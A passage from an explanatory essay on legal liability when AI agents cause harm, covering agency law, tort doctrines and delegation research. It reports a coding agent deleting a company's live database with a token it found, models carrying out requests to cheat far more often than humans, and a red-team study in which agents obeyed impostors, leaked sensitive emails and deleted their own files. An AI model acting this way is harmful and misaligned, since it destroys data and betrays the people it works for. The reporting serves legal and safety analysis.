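| PocketOS, the deployer and user | The task, the project's own rules and the place where the token was stored | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, or keeping a recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor's maker, which developed the agent | The agent's built-in instructions and its system for approving commands | Blocking the command until a person approved it |
| Anthropic, which developed the model | The training | A model more inclined to stop and ask when unsure |
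| Railway, the cloud provider | The tools: types of token, the delete command and the backups | A delay or a confirmation step before deletion |

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API. It has since extended the delay to the API. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. Crane does not explain why they failed or say whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without asking.

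Cheong and colleagues argue that when many companies shape an agent, it becomes very hard to prove who caused a harm. In this case, the harder question is who should have acted. The chain of events was public within four days, and one working safeguard would probably have prevented the loss, so several omissions were causes in the ordinary legal sense that the loss would not have happened without them. Railway bears much of the responsibility, because a delay protects every customer, however badly an agent guesses. But Railway was not the agent's developer, deployer or user, so a rule that divides responsibility among those three would leave it out.

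### Shadow principals

PocketOS would be the only principal in an ordinary agency relationship, since the agent was working for it. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) argues that developers are also principals of a kind, with "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that is supposed to act for its user. That fairly describes Anthropic's position. Its training affected everything the agent did, in ways PocketOS could not inspect, but nobody at Anthropic chose the task or the deletion.

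*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) had already used the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers. Some evidence supports including advertisers. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

Agency law has rules for agents who serve two principals, but they require both principals to know and consent. It also recognises undisclosed principals, who are hidden from the other side of a deal, but a shadow principal's influence is hidden from the user as well. Lee thinks lawyers should adapt agency law to this situation rather than abandon it.

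One objection is that influence is not the same as control. A driving school affects how its pupils drive for decades, but it is not held responsible for their accidents. Developers differ from driving schools when they can keep changing the agent after it starts work. The Restatement's comment suggests how to distinguish control from influence. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor it, change its instructions and withdraw it, so it has something like a continuing right of control. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has given up most of that control. What remains within the manufacturer's control is also relevant under EU product liability law.

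### The provider as the legal agent

An earlier draft of *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong and colleagues, argues instead that the legal agent is the deployer, meaning the company that offers the service. Its example is LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches manuscripts to hundreds of publishers. An author who signs up is the principal, and LitAI is the agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. The software cannot be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's.

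This would give users someone to sue for disloyalty. If LitAI's software favoured its partner publishers, LitAI would have breached its own duty to the author. However, according to the draft, providers can narrow such duties in their terms of service, which few users read or could negotiate.

The draft's idea would not have helped PocketOS. The draft says that a person who uses Cursor to update a blog has no agency relationship with anyone, because Cursor works under the user's name. If so, a company could avoid an agent's duties by having its software sign messages with the user's name. The later version of the paper drops the idea and concludes that no single party fits the role of agent. It suggests that legislators give each company in the supply chain its own duties, and that courts sometimes presume fault when a defendant holds the evidence.

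Cheong and colleagues also point out that strangers can take partial control of an agent. In another 2026 study they cite, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers and bank accounts, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. The stranger may be held responsible for that, but only if the victim can find them.

### Borrowed servants

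Courts have dealt with split control over human workers for about two centuries. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts use the borrowed servant rule to decide which firm is vicariously liable for the worker's mistakes. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Under the contract, the driver was the stevedores' employee. But the stevedores could only tell him what to lift, not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable.

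On this reasoning, the user of an AI agent is like the stevedores and the developer is like the harbour authority, because training largely determines how the agent works. The comparison supports Yao's view that liability belongs mainly with developers. But the comparison is imperfect because Rosa could have told her agent exactly how to manage the heating, while the stevedores had no right to tell the driver how to work the crane.

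The traditional rule also requires a court to choose one employer. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal abandoned that requirement. A fitter's mate on loan to another firm crawled through a factory duct, damaged the sprinkler system and caused a flood. People from both firms were supervising him and either could have stopped him, so the judges held both firms liable and made each pay half.

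*Viasystems* suits AI agents better, because several parties can often stop the same act. But like other forms of vicarious liability, it requires a careless worker, so courts could use it to divide damages among those parties only if they judged an agent's conduct as they would a human's.

### Joint liability and contribution

When several parties are themselves at fault, courts can use a more general method, joint and several liability, which Lior would also apply to an AI system's principals. The victim can collect the full loss from any party at fault, and whoever pays can claim a contribution from the others. Suppose a car rental firm lost $10,000 because of the deletion, and a court considered PocketOS 50% responsible, Railway 30% and Cursor's maker 20%. The firm could collect all $10,000 from Railway, which could then claim $5,000 from PocketOS and $2,000 from Cursor's maker.

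Under joint liability, the other two would have to cover PocketOS's share if it went bankrupt. Many American states have restricted this rule, so a defendant there may owe only its own percentage. In that case the rental firm would lose $5,000.

This method suits split control well because the victim does not have to work out who influenced what before getting paid. But it applies only to parties that are liable to the victim, and that may be PocketOS alone. The rental firm has a contract only with PocketOS. Its loss is purely financial, and negligence law in England and most American states rarely compensates people for such loss when a stranger causes it. PocketOS would therefore have to rely on its contracts to recover money from Railway and Cursor's maker, and those contracts may limit what they owe.

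Someone is liable to the rental firm, so there is no accountability gap, but a small company may have to pay for the whole loss when larger companies could easily have prevented it. If an agent had damaged a hospital's equipment or injured a patient, more of the companies behind it might be directly liable, and contribution would work better.

### Levels of autonomy

Some proposals would set in advance how responsibility shifts between the parties. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, rates agents from 1 to 5 based on how open-ended their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can use.

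At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to the developer and to companies that build the model into their products. A level 5 agent makes and carries out decisions with minimal human involvement, so its developer and provider bear more of the liability. The levels would help a court decide how much care to expect from each party, but Interface does not intend them to replace negligence law.

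The model for this is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is generally not guilty of offences arising from the way the car drives itself. The company that has vouched for the car is responsible to the regulator for how it drives. The car can signal the user-in-charge to take over, and they become responsible again once they have had enough time to do so. For civil claims, a 2018 Act requires the car's insurer to pay the victim promptly, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

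Interface treats these statutes as a sliding scale, but the 2024 Act has a single test, which is whether the authorities have approved a vehicle as self-driving. The person inside can also tell when the system is switched on. AI agents have no official approval and no such switch. PocketOS's agent was perhaps at level 2 or 3 when it started its routine task, and closer to level 5 when it went looking for a token. PocketOS bears most of the loss if the rating depends on what it asked the agent to do, but the developers bear more if the rating depends on what the agent actually did.

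The scale also gives users and developers bad incentives. Interface lists the ability to work from vague goals as a sign of an autonomous agent. If courts rated an agent's autonomy by how its user had used it, users could reduce their own responsibility by giving vaguer instructions, as they can under the contractor rule. Developers could lower the autonomy rating by adding approval requests that nobody reads.

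Under the 2018 Act, a person who carelessly lets a car drive itself when this is inappropriate cannot claim from the insurer for an accident caused entirely by that decision. A similar rule for AI agents could keep some responsibility on people who delegate tasks they should have done themselves.

### The Operational Agency Graph

Mukherjee and Chang would decide each case on evidence about the particular agent. They do not want the law to treat it as a person, but they think its behaviour can reveal the choices of the people who shaped it. Under what they call operational agency, the agent's pursuit of goals serves as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The Operational Agency Graph places this evidence on a map of causes. For PocketOS, an investigator might proceed like this:

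1. Mark every person, company and AI system involved, and draw an arrow wherever one influenced another. One arrow would run from Anthropic to the model, and another from Railway's API to the deletion.
2. Examine the agent's behaviour. It was trying to fix a credential, it apparently did not predict that live data would disappear, and its safety rules were only written instructions.
3. Follow the arrows back from each finding to a human decision, such as Railway's decision to let programs delete volumes immediately.
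4. Judge each decision under existing law, for instance by asking whether it was negligent.

The graph is most useful when agents start other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches "ScraperBots", which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing unlawful and did not know about the copying, while the developer can say its product has many lawful uses. A graph would draw attention to who made the decisions in between, such as letting CreatorBot launch other agents without limits.

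Such a map depends on records that may not exist. Cheong and colleagues say that companies currently design their logs for debugging, not for establishing responsibility. Without internal records, an outsider often cannot tell whether a company was careless, knowingly took a risk or restricted one feature to prevent a worse harm. In an earlier draft, they warn that companies facing liability might discard their logs. Courts could discourage this by assuming that any missing records a company should have kept would have counted against it.

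If PocketOS and Railway could each have prevented the deletion, both are causes of it, and even a complete graph would not show which should pay more. A court has to decide what it was reasonable to expect from each, as the law of contribution already requires. The graph, like the questions Yao would have courts ask about an interaction log, is therefore a good way to organise evidence, but it does not replace a test of responsibility.

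### Which agent did it?

PocketOS knew which agent had deleted its data, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, set in 2030, in which nobody knows which agent caused the harm. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI investigators arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

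Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. They think the law needs thick identity so that it can give AI agents their own reasons to behave. In one of their examples, a shop worker goes on a killing rampage and only the employer can be liable, so the law does little to deter the worker, who is best able to prevent the killings. The law must also penalise the right agent. In another example, Anna gets the blame for everything her identical twin Betty does, so Betty has no reason to stop.

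Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work as follows:

1. Identifiable humans own a registered company that can hold property, make contracts and be sued, but AI agents run it.
2. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager passes limited permissions to other agents, including any copies it makes.
4. A contract or payment binds the A-corp only if it carries the certificate, so anyone can trace it to the company and its owners.
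5. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it. Its owners may be liable as well if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop thick identity. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose their agents badly would lose their resources and disappear.

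Cheong and colleagues argue that liability cannot deter an AI agent because it has nothing to lose. An A-corp would give it something to lose, but that would deter only an agent with goals beyond its current task. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential, and there is no sign that it had any further goal. It also seems to have misunderstood what it was deleting, and penalties deter deliberate harm more reliably than they prevent mistakes.

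A more practical objection is that owners could give an A-corp very little money. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the pedestrian claimed it was one of ten such companies in the same business. The state's highest court held that he had not shown enough to make the shareholder behind them pay personally. Anyone who wanted to run risky agents cheaply could set up A-corps in the same way. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar limit in Roman law. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered his slave to make, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better, and it would work whether or not AI agents respond to penalties.

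The certificate also helps only when somebody checks for it. A bank could refuse a payment without one, but the contractor's router would have let the agents in anyway. For services that do check, such as banks and shops, a register linking each agent to a person or company would provide thin identity without creating a new kind of legal person. Investigators would then have someone to question, who might be the householder, the company that ran the first agent, or a stranger who had misled it.

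## How much control people keep when they delegate

Once investigators have found the person behind an agent, blame under these tests depends on what that person intended, had a right to direct or could have stopped. Rosa could have told her agent to keep the pipes warm, and Ines could have paused all 40 of hers. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have collected a good deal of evidence on whether people use such powers and what they have in mind when they let an agent decide how to do a task.

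### Exact rules, examples and vague goals

Rosa was vague because she had not thought about the pipes, but other people may be vague because they want a dishonest result and would rather not ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

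In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they could instruct in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following exact rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
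| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program given a vague goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The figure for the dial overstates the cheating, because only the most accurate of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. They think people avoid lying partly because they do not want to see themselves as liars. That is hard to avoid when writing a rule that changes every 1 to a 6, but easier when turning a dial and leaving the details to the program.

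A test that excused people for giving vague instructions would excuse most of the cheats in this experiment. The contractor rule, for example, would excuse them because they chose a goal and left the method of inflating the rolls to the program. But they probably had a good idea of what would happen. When the researchers showed the three sets of examples to a separate group, the most common prediction for each set was correct. Courts should therefore ask what the user expected the agent to do, which may be much more specific than what the user said.

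The dial is an unusual way to instruct an agent, though. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as users of AI agents normally do. They said only about 25% of these instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with exact rules, although outside raters put the figure at 40%. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other humans. This study is a better guide than the dial to someone like Heyneman, who asked for a speaking slot. Ines's instruction to collect as much overdue money as possible is more like turning the dial all the way to profit.

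The stakes were also tiny, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the rolls. A business owner has more to gain from a vague instruction, but also more to lose if it goes wrong. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reported for a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

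### Requests that humans refuse

A human delegate can refuse to carry out an instruction. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to AI models and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply. They then repeated the comparison with a task in which participants declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

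The researchers tried to make the models more honest by adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-rolling task. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a developer cannot write such a ban for every task an agent might receive.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to current agents. The comparison still matters for vicarious liability. An employee protects strangers by sometimes refusing to do wrong and by being someone they can sue. An AI agent cannot be sued and may not reliably refuse to do wrong, which is a reason to expect more care from the person who instructs it.

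### How often users step in

The best data on real use come from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%.

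Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic infers that experienced users had stopped approving each step and started monitoring the work as a whole. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, rather than to catch a dangerous action.

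Much of a user's control may lie in such corrections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that, in a study of 11,579 coding sessions, developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined it as they went along. A court that read only the first message would often underestimate how much direction the user gave. Heyneman may have given almost no instructions after his first message, because he went to bed.

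Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These figures are estimates by an AI model, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), and a loose instruction leaves the most to the agent when the task is complex. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the message accepting the sponsorship in Davos would probably have been one.

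### Approval prompts and automation bias

An approval prompt stops an action until the user agrees, which seems to give the user complete control over it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate does not show that users were careless.

The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work through an outside vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

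People tend to rely on an automated system and overlook its mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored simulated flight instruments with a computer aid missed many events that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid caught nearly all of them. Repeating a warning makes this worse, because people pay less attention to it each time.

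The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than usual to care about the damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most approval prompts with "auto mode", in which another program vets each action. It reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But OpenAI, a competitor, likewise says that its users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

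An independent survey of 203 developers found much the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or connecting to outside services, without looking closely. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did this. Careful code review would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the deletion was an action and never appeared in the code.

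Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result matters for criminal law, where recklessness depends on awareness of a risk. Unlike Nadia, who had never read a warning, many of these developers had read one and approved actions anyway, which brings them closer to recklessness. A prosecutor would still have to show that they were aware of the relevant risk, because someone who has read about agents leaving passwords in code may not realise that an agent might delete a database.

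People do exercise judgement when they are asked to approve a plan for the whole task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of such plans. Some of these rejections are probably about style or efficiency, but they show that the users have read the plan. A court should therefore give more weight to approval of a plan than to one of many routine approvals of individual actions.

A control-based test should also check whether a person or an agent gave each approval. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of 263 changes made under this rule, 71 rested solely on an approval that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In an interaction log that recorded only account names, all 71 would have looked like human approvals.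 Many users do not keep even that record, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

Auto mode moves some control from the user to the developer. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The company now decides which actions the checking program blocks, and the user sees only some of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision by its developer and does not follow automatically from its abilities. A developer that takes over the checking should accept more responsibility for what gets through, even if its program checks better than most people do. But users also decide how much control to keep. Before the change, a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched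 off altogether, and the people who switched them off have little reason to complain that they weren't asked.

### Owners and strangers

Approval and interruption are useful only if the agent follows instructions from the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, a shared chat server and wide access to their own computers. Each agent had an owner who had configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

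The 124 emails that Cheong and colleagues mention come from this study. The agent, Ash, first gave a researcher who was not its owner only a list of senders and subjects, then the text of nine emails. Another agent refused a stranger's direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

Ash could also mistake someone else for its owner. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in a chat where Ash already knew them, Ash checked the account number and refused to obey. But when the researcher opened a new private chat under the false name, Ash accepted them as its owner, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave them administrative access.

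In one case, a researcher told the agent Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset its whole email account and asked the researcher twice to confirm. The reset cut Ash off from its email but left the original message on the email provider's server. Several scholars and companies recommend a confirmation step before any irreversible action. Ash took that step, but it asked the researcher, who was not its owner and had no right to decide.

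These cases are difficult for any test based on a right of control, because only the owner had the legal right to direct Ash, but in practice anyone insistent enough could do it. The owner still had power over Ash, though. In another case, a researcher kept reproaching Ash for naming people in a public post until it agreed to leave the chat server. Ash had been promising to leave for more than an hour when the owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should remove whoever wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. In the terms of command responsibility, the owner had effective control while paying attention but very little otherwise.

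Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault for the email reset, but do not choose among them: the stranger, the agent, the owner, the developers of the agent software and the company that trained the model. The stranger seems the easiest to hold responsible, at least outside an authorised experiment, because they asked for the reset and confirmed it twice. Under the instrument rule, Ash was the stranger's tool at that moment. The owner and the developers might also be negligent for giving an agent so much access and no reliable way to recognise its owner. Their responsibility matters most when the stranger has disappeared.

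The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses. The agents also resisted many attempts, refusing to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages and ignoring commands hidden in an image. They ran on models from early 2026, and their refusals suggest that newer models are less compliant than the ones that helped people cheat at dice, at least when a request is obviously wrong.

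### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that a human operator can absorb the blame when a complex system fails. She calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it because the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had very little control.

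One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally did it. Automation left them with little control in normal flight, and they had to take over in an emergency.

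An employee who approves an agent's actions can be in a similar position. Suppose Ines's company had responded to Monday's threat by hiring a reviewer to approve every message. After a few hundred messages, the reviewer would probably be about as alert as the testers who caught one dangerous command in 20. If a threat got through, the company could produce a record showing that a human had approved it. Blaming the reviewer would be a mistake, since almost nobody could do the job as the company had designed it. The company could easily find out how often its reviewers miss threats by slipping in a few fake ones, as Anthropic's vendor did.

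Elish's idea can excuse too much if it covers everyone who failed to notice something. A freelance programmer who switches off the prompts to save time also has little control when the agent deletes a client's files but, unlike the reviewer, chose to give it up. It therefore matters more who designed the arrangement, and whether the person working under it could have refused, than what that person could control at the moment of harm.

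### Whom the public blames

Survey results are mixed on whether people instinctively blame the nearest human. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents involving cars that a human and a computer drove together, and found that participants blamed the human more when both made mistakes. Other studies of self-driving cars have found that people blame the system more.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments that address the problem of loose instructions more directly. Participants in the UK and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

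| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Asked for nothing of the kind, and the AI set its own goal | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame falls sharply between the first version and the second, where the AI chooses the means. This supports the suspicion that people are more forgiving when the user did not choose the harmful step. But the AI's greater autonomy may not be the reason, because the users' intentions also differed. Only the first user ordered a crime. Between the second and third versions, the AI becomes much more autonomous while the user still has no plan to hack, and the user's blame hardly changes. Intention therefore seems to explain the drop at least as well as autonomy does.

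The blame rating of 49 in the third row is harder to justify, because that user had not even asked for money. Participants may have felt that anyone who uses such a system accepts some responsibility for it. That could be reasonable if the user knew the system was dangerous, but otherwise it looks like the misplaced blame that Elish described.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. Their ratings were similar whether the developer had found the danger in testing and ignored it or had never tested at all. The public seems to agree here with Gervais and Nay, who would treat a company that deliberately avoids testing its agent as wilfully blind.

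In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had again asked only for money. If a description of the software's parts can nearly halve someone's blame, these ratings are a poor guide to how much blame that person deserves. They are still useful to lawyers, because jurors may react the same way and a defendant can choose how to describe the system.

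Surveys may also miss what Elish was describing, because participants learn exactly who did what. After a real accident, the company often holds the logs and gives the first account of events. A newspaper reader told only that an employee approved the message may blame the employee, but might change their mind on learning that it was the four-hundredth message that day.

Participants also gave a lot of blame to the AI, which cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence. If jurors did the same in court and this reduced what the humans owed, the victim would receive less compensation. Judges could avoid this by telling jurors to divide fault only among people and companies.

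## Rules that assign liability without asking who was in control

Judges can tell jurors to divide fault among people and companies, but this does not help when none of them was at fault. If Rosa chose a reputable agent and its developer tested it properly, neither is at fault, but the violin maker has still lost a workshop full of violins. Some rules would make somebody pay anyway, regardless of who controlled the agent.

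In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a Lancashire mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The contractors he hired to build the reservoir had carelessly left some old mine shafts unsealed. The owner had taken no part in the work and had not been careless, but the court ruled that people who keep something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay when it does. English courts have since confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous uses of land, and American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting.

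People who want such rules for AI agents point out that control tests can reward a user for giving vague instructions or a company for removing a stop button, and that the evidence of control is usually in the defendant's hands. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when a few AI companies keep their design and safety choices secret. Its model bill would extend strict liability for ultra-hazardous activities to the developers of the most powerful AI systems. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help the violin maker.

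### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs act on behalf of people but have no intentions of their own, so if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI. They propose objective standards, which don't depend on what anybody was actually thinking. A court can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. These standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program. Using an AI agent instead of a person would not lower anyone's duty of care.

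Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues a journalist must prove that the journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs, but a program cannot be afraid. Ayres and Balkin compare a program that invents scandals to a badly designed product, and would ask whether the companies that made it had done enough to reduce the risk. In copyright, they would let AI companies rely on fair use if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement. Under that test, a court would not have to decide whether Mara or the model's developer had chosen the fox.

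The theory would help the buyer in the van example, where the seller's agent lied about the van's history. The buyer would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, only that the seller or the developer had taken too few precautions against false statements. The buyer might recover less, though, since English courts award wider damages for deceit than for carelessness. The theory also leaves open which of the people behind the agent should pay.

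### Avoiding losses and insuring against them

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, because that party will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. For Rosa's agent, that party is probably the developer, which could add a warning about frozen pipes once for all its customers.

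Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this kind of economic analysis and finds that AI is mostly like other products. Herbosch thinks the distinctive problems arise with highly complex or opaque systems, and with systems that mostly benefit people other than their developers or deployers. A company that must pay for all the harm an agent does, but receives only a small part of the benefit, may withdraw the agent even if it does more good than harm.

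Herbosch therefore wants targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. One is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, while a claim about a design usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative existed. The classification would help some victims, but developers usually train a model on the data they meant to use, so the flaw is unlike an accidental crack in a bottle. The change would help the violin maker only if bad data had caused the agent's mistake.

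On causation, Herbosch points to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Some American courts award damages for the lost chance of survival. If a developer's missing safeguard would have prevented 40% of similar accidents, a court could in principle award the victim 40% of the loss.

The party who can avoid a loss most cheaply may not be the one who can insure against it most cheaply. The violin maker knows what the violins are worth and can buy an ordinary property policy, while Rosa's insurer would have to guess what her agent might damage. Assigning losses only by who can insure most cheaply would often leave them with the victim, which would be a poor result because neither Rosa nor the developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the next accident.

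Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is more optimistic about liability insurance. Insurers such as Munich Re already cover some AI risks, and they can use premiums and conditions to make customers more careful. As they collect data on accidents, they should get better at pricing the risk. Lior accepts that insurance has drawbacks, including that insured people may take less care.

Lior also suggests market share liability when nobody can tell whose AI caused the harm. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other conditions after their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, and could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless it proved it had not made the pills. Under this rule, plaintiffs do not have to prove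 who caused the harm or who had control.

Courts have rarely applied market-share liability outside the DES cases, because it depends on the products being interchangeable. Lior thinks many AI models are similar enough. The models may be, but agents also differ in their instructions, tools and permissions. In the hypothetical break-in at the defence contractor, a company whose agents could not scan networks at all would have good reason to object to paying a share of the damages.

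### In defence of control tests

People usually defend control tests by saying it is unfair to make someone pay for what they could not prevent. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the law should punish only those who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. This is a powerful objection to criminal convictions without control, but a weaker one when a company only has to pay damages. Rosa's case falls between these two, since a bill for a dozen violins could close her bookshop.

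Fairness to victims also depends partly on control. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their treatment. The driver accepted some of the risk and could have driven the car themselves, while the patient had no say. PocketOS is more like the driver, and its customers are more like the patient.

Control tests also encourage supervision. Ines has more reason to read complaints if she will be blamed for a threat she could have stopped than if the developer always pays. Economists usually answer that a victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages, which would give PocketOS a reason to keep better backups. But that does not work when the victim is a stranger. Reducing the violin maker's damages would not make Rosa more careful, so she would have to owe part of the loss herself.

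Calabresi's approach still depends partly on control, since a party can avoid a loss cheaply only if it has some power over the risk. But that power is over a whole class of accidents, often long before any of them happens, whereas most control tests concern power over one worker or one act. A developer can therefore be the right party to pay even though it had never heard of Rosa.

### Negligence and the path to the harm

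Claimants usually seek compensation by suing for negligence, and control is only part of the test. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

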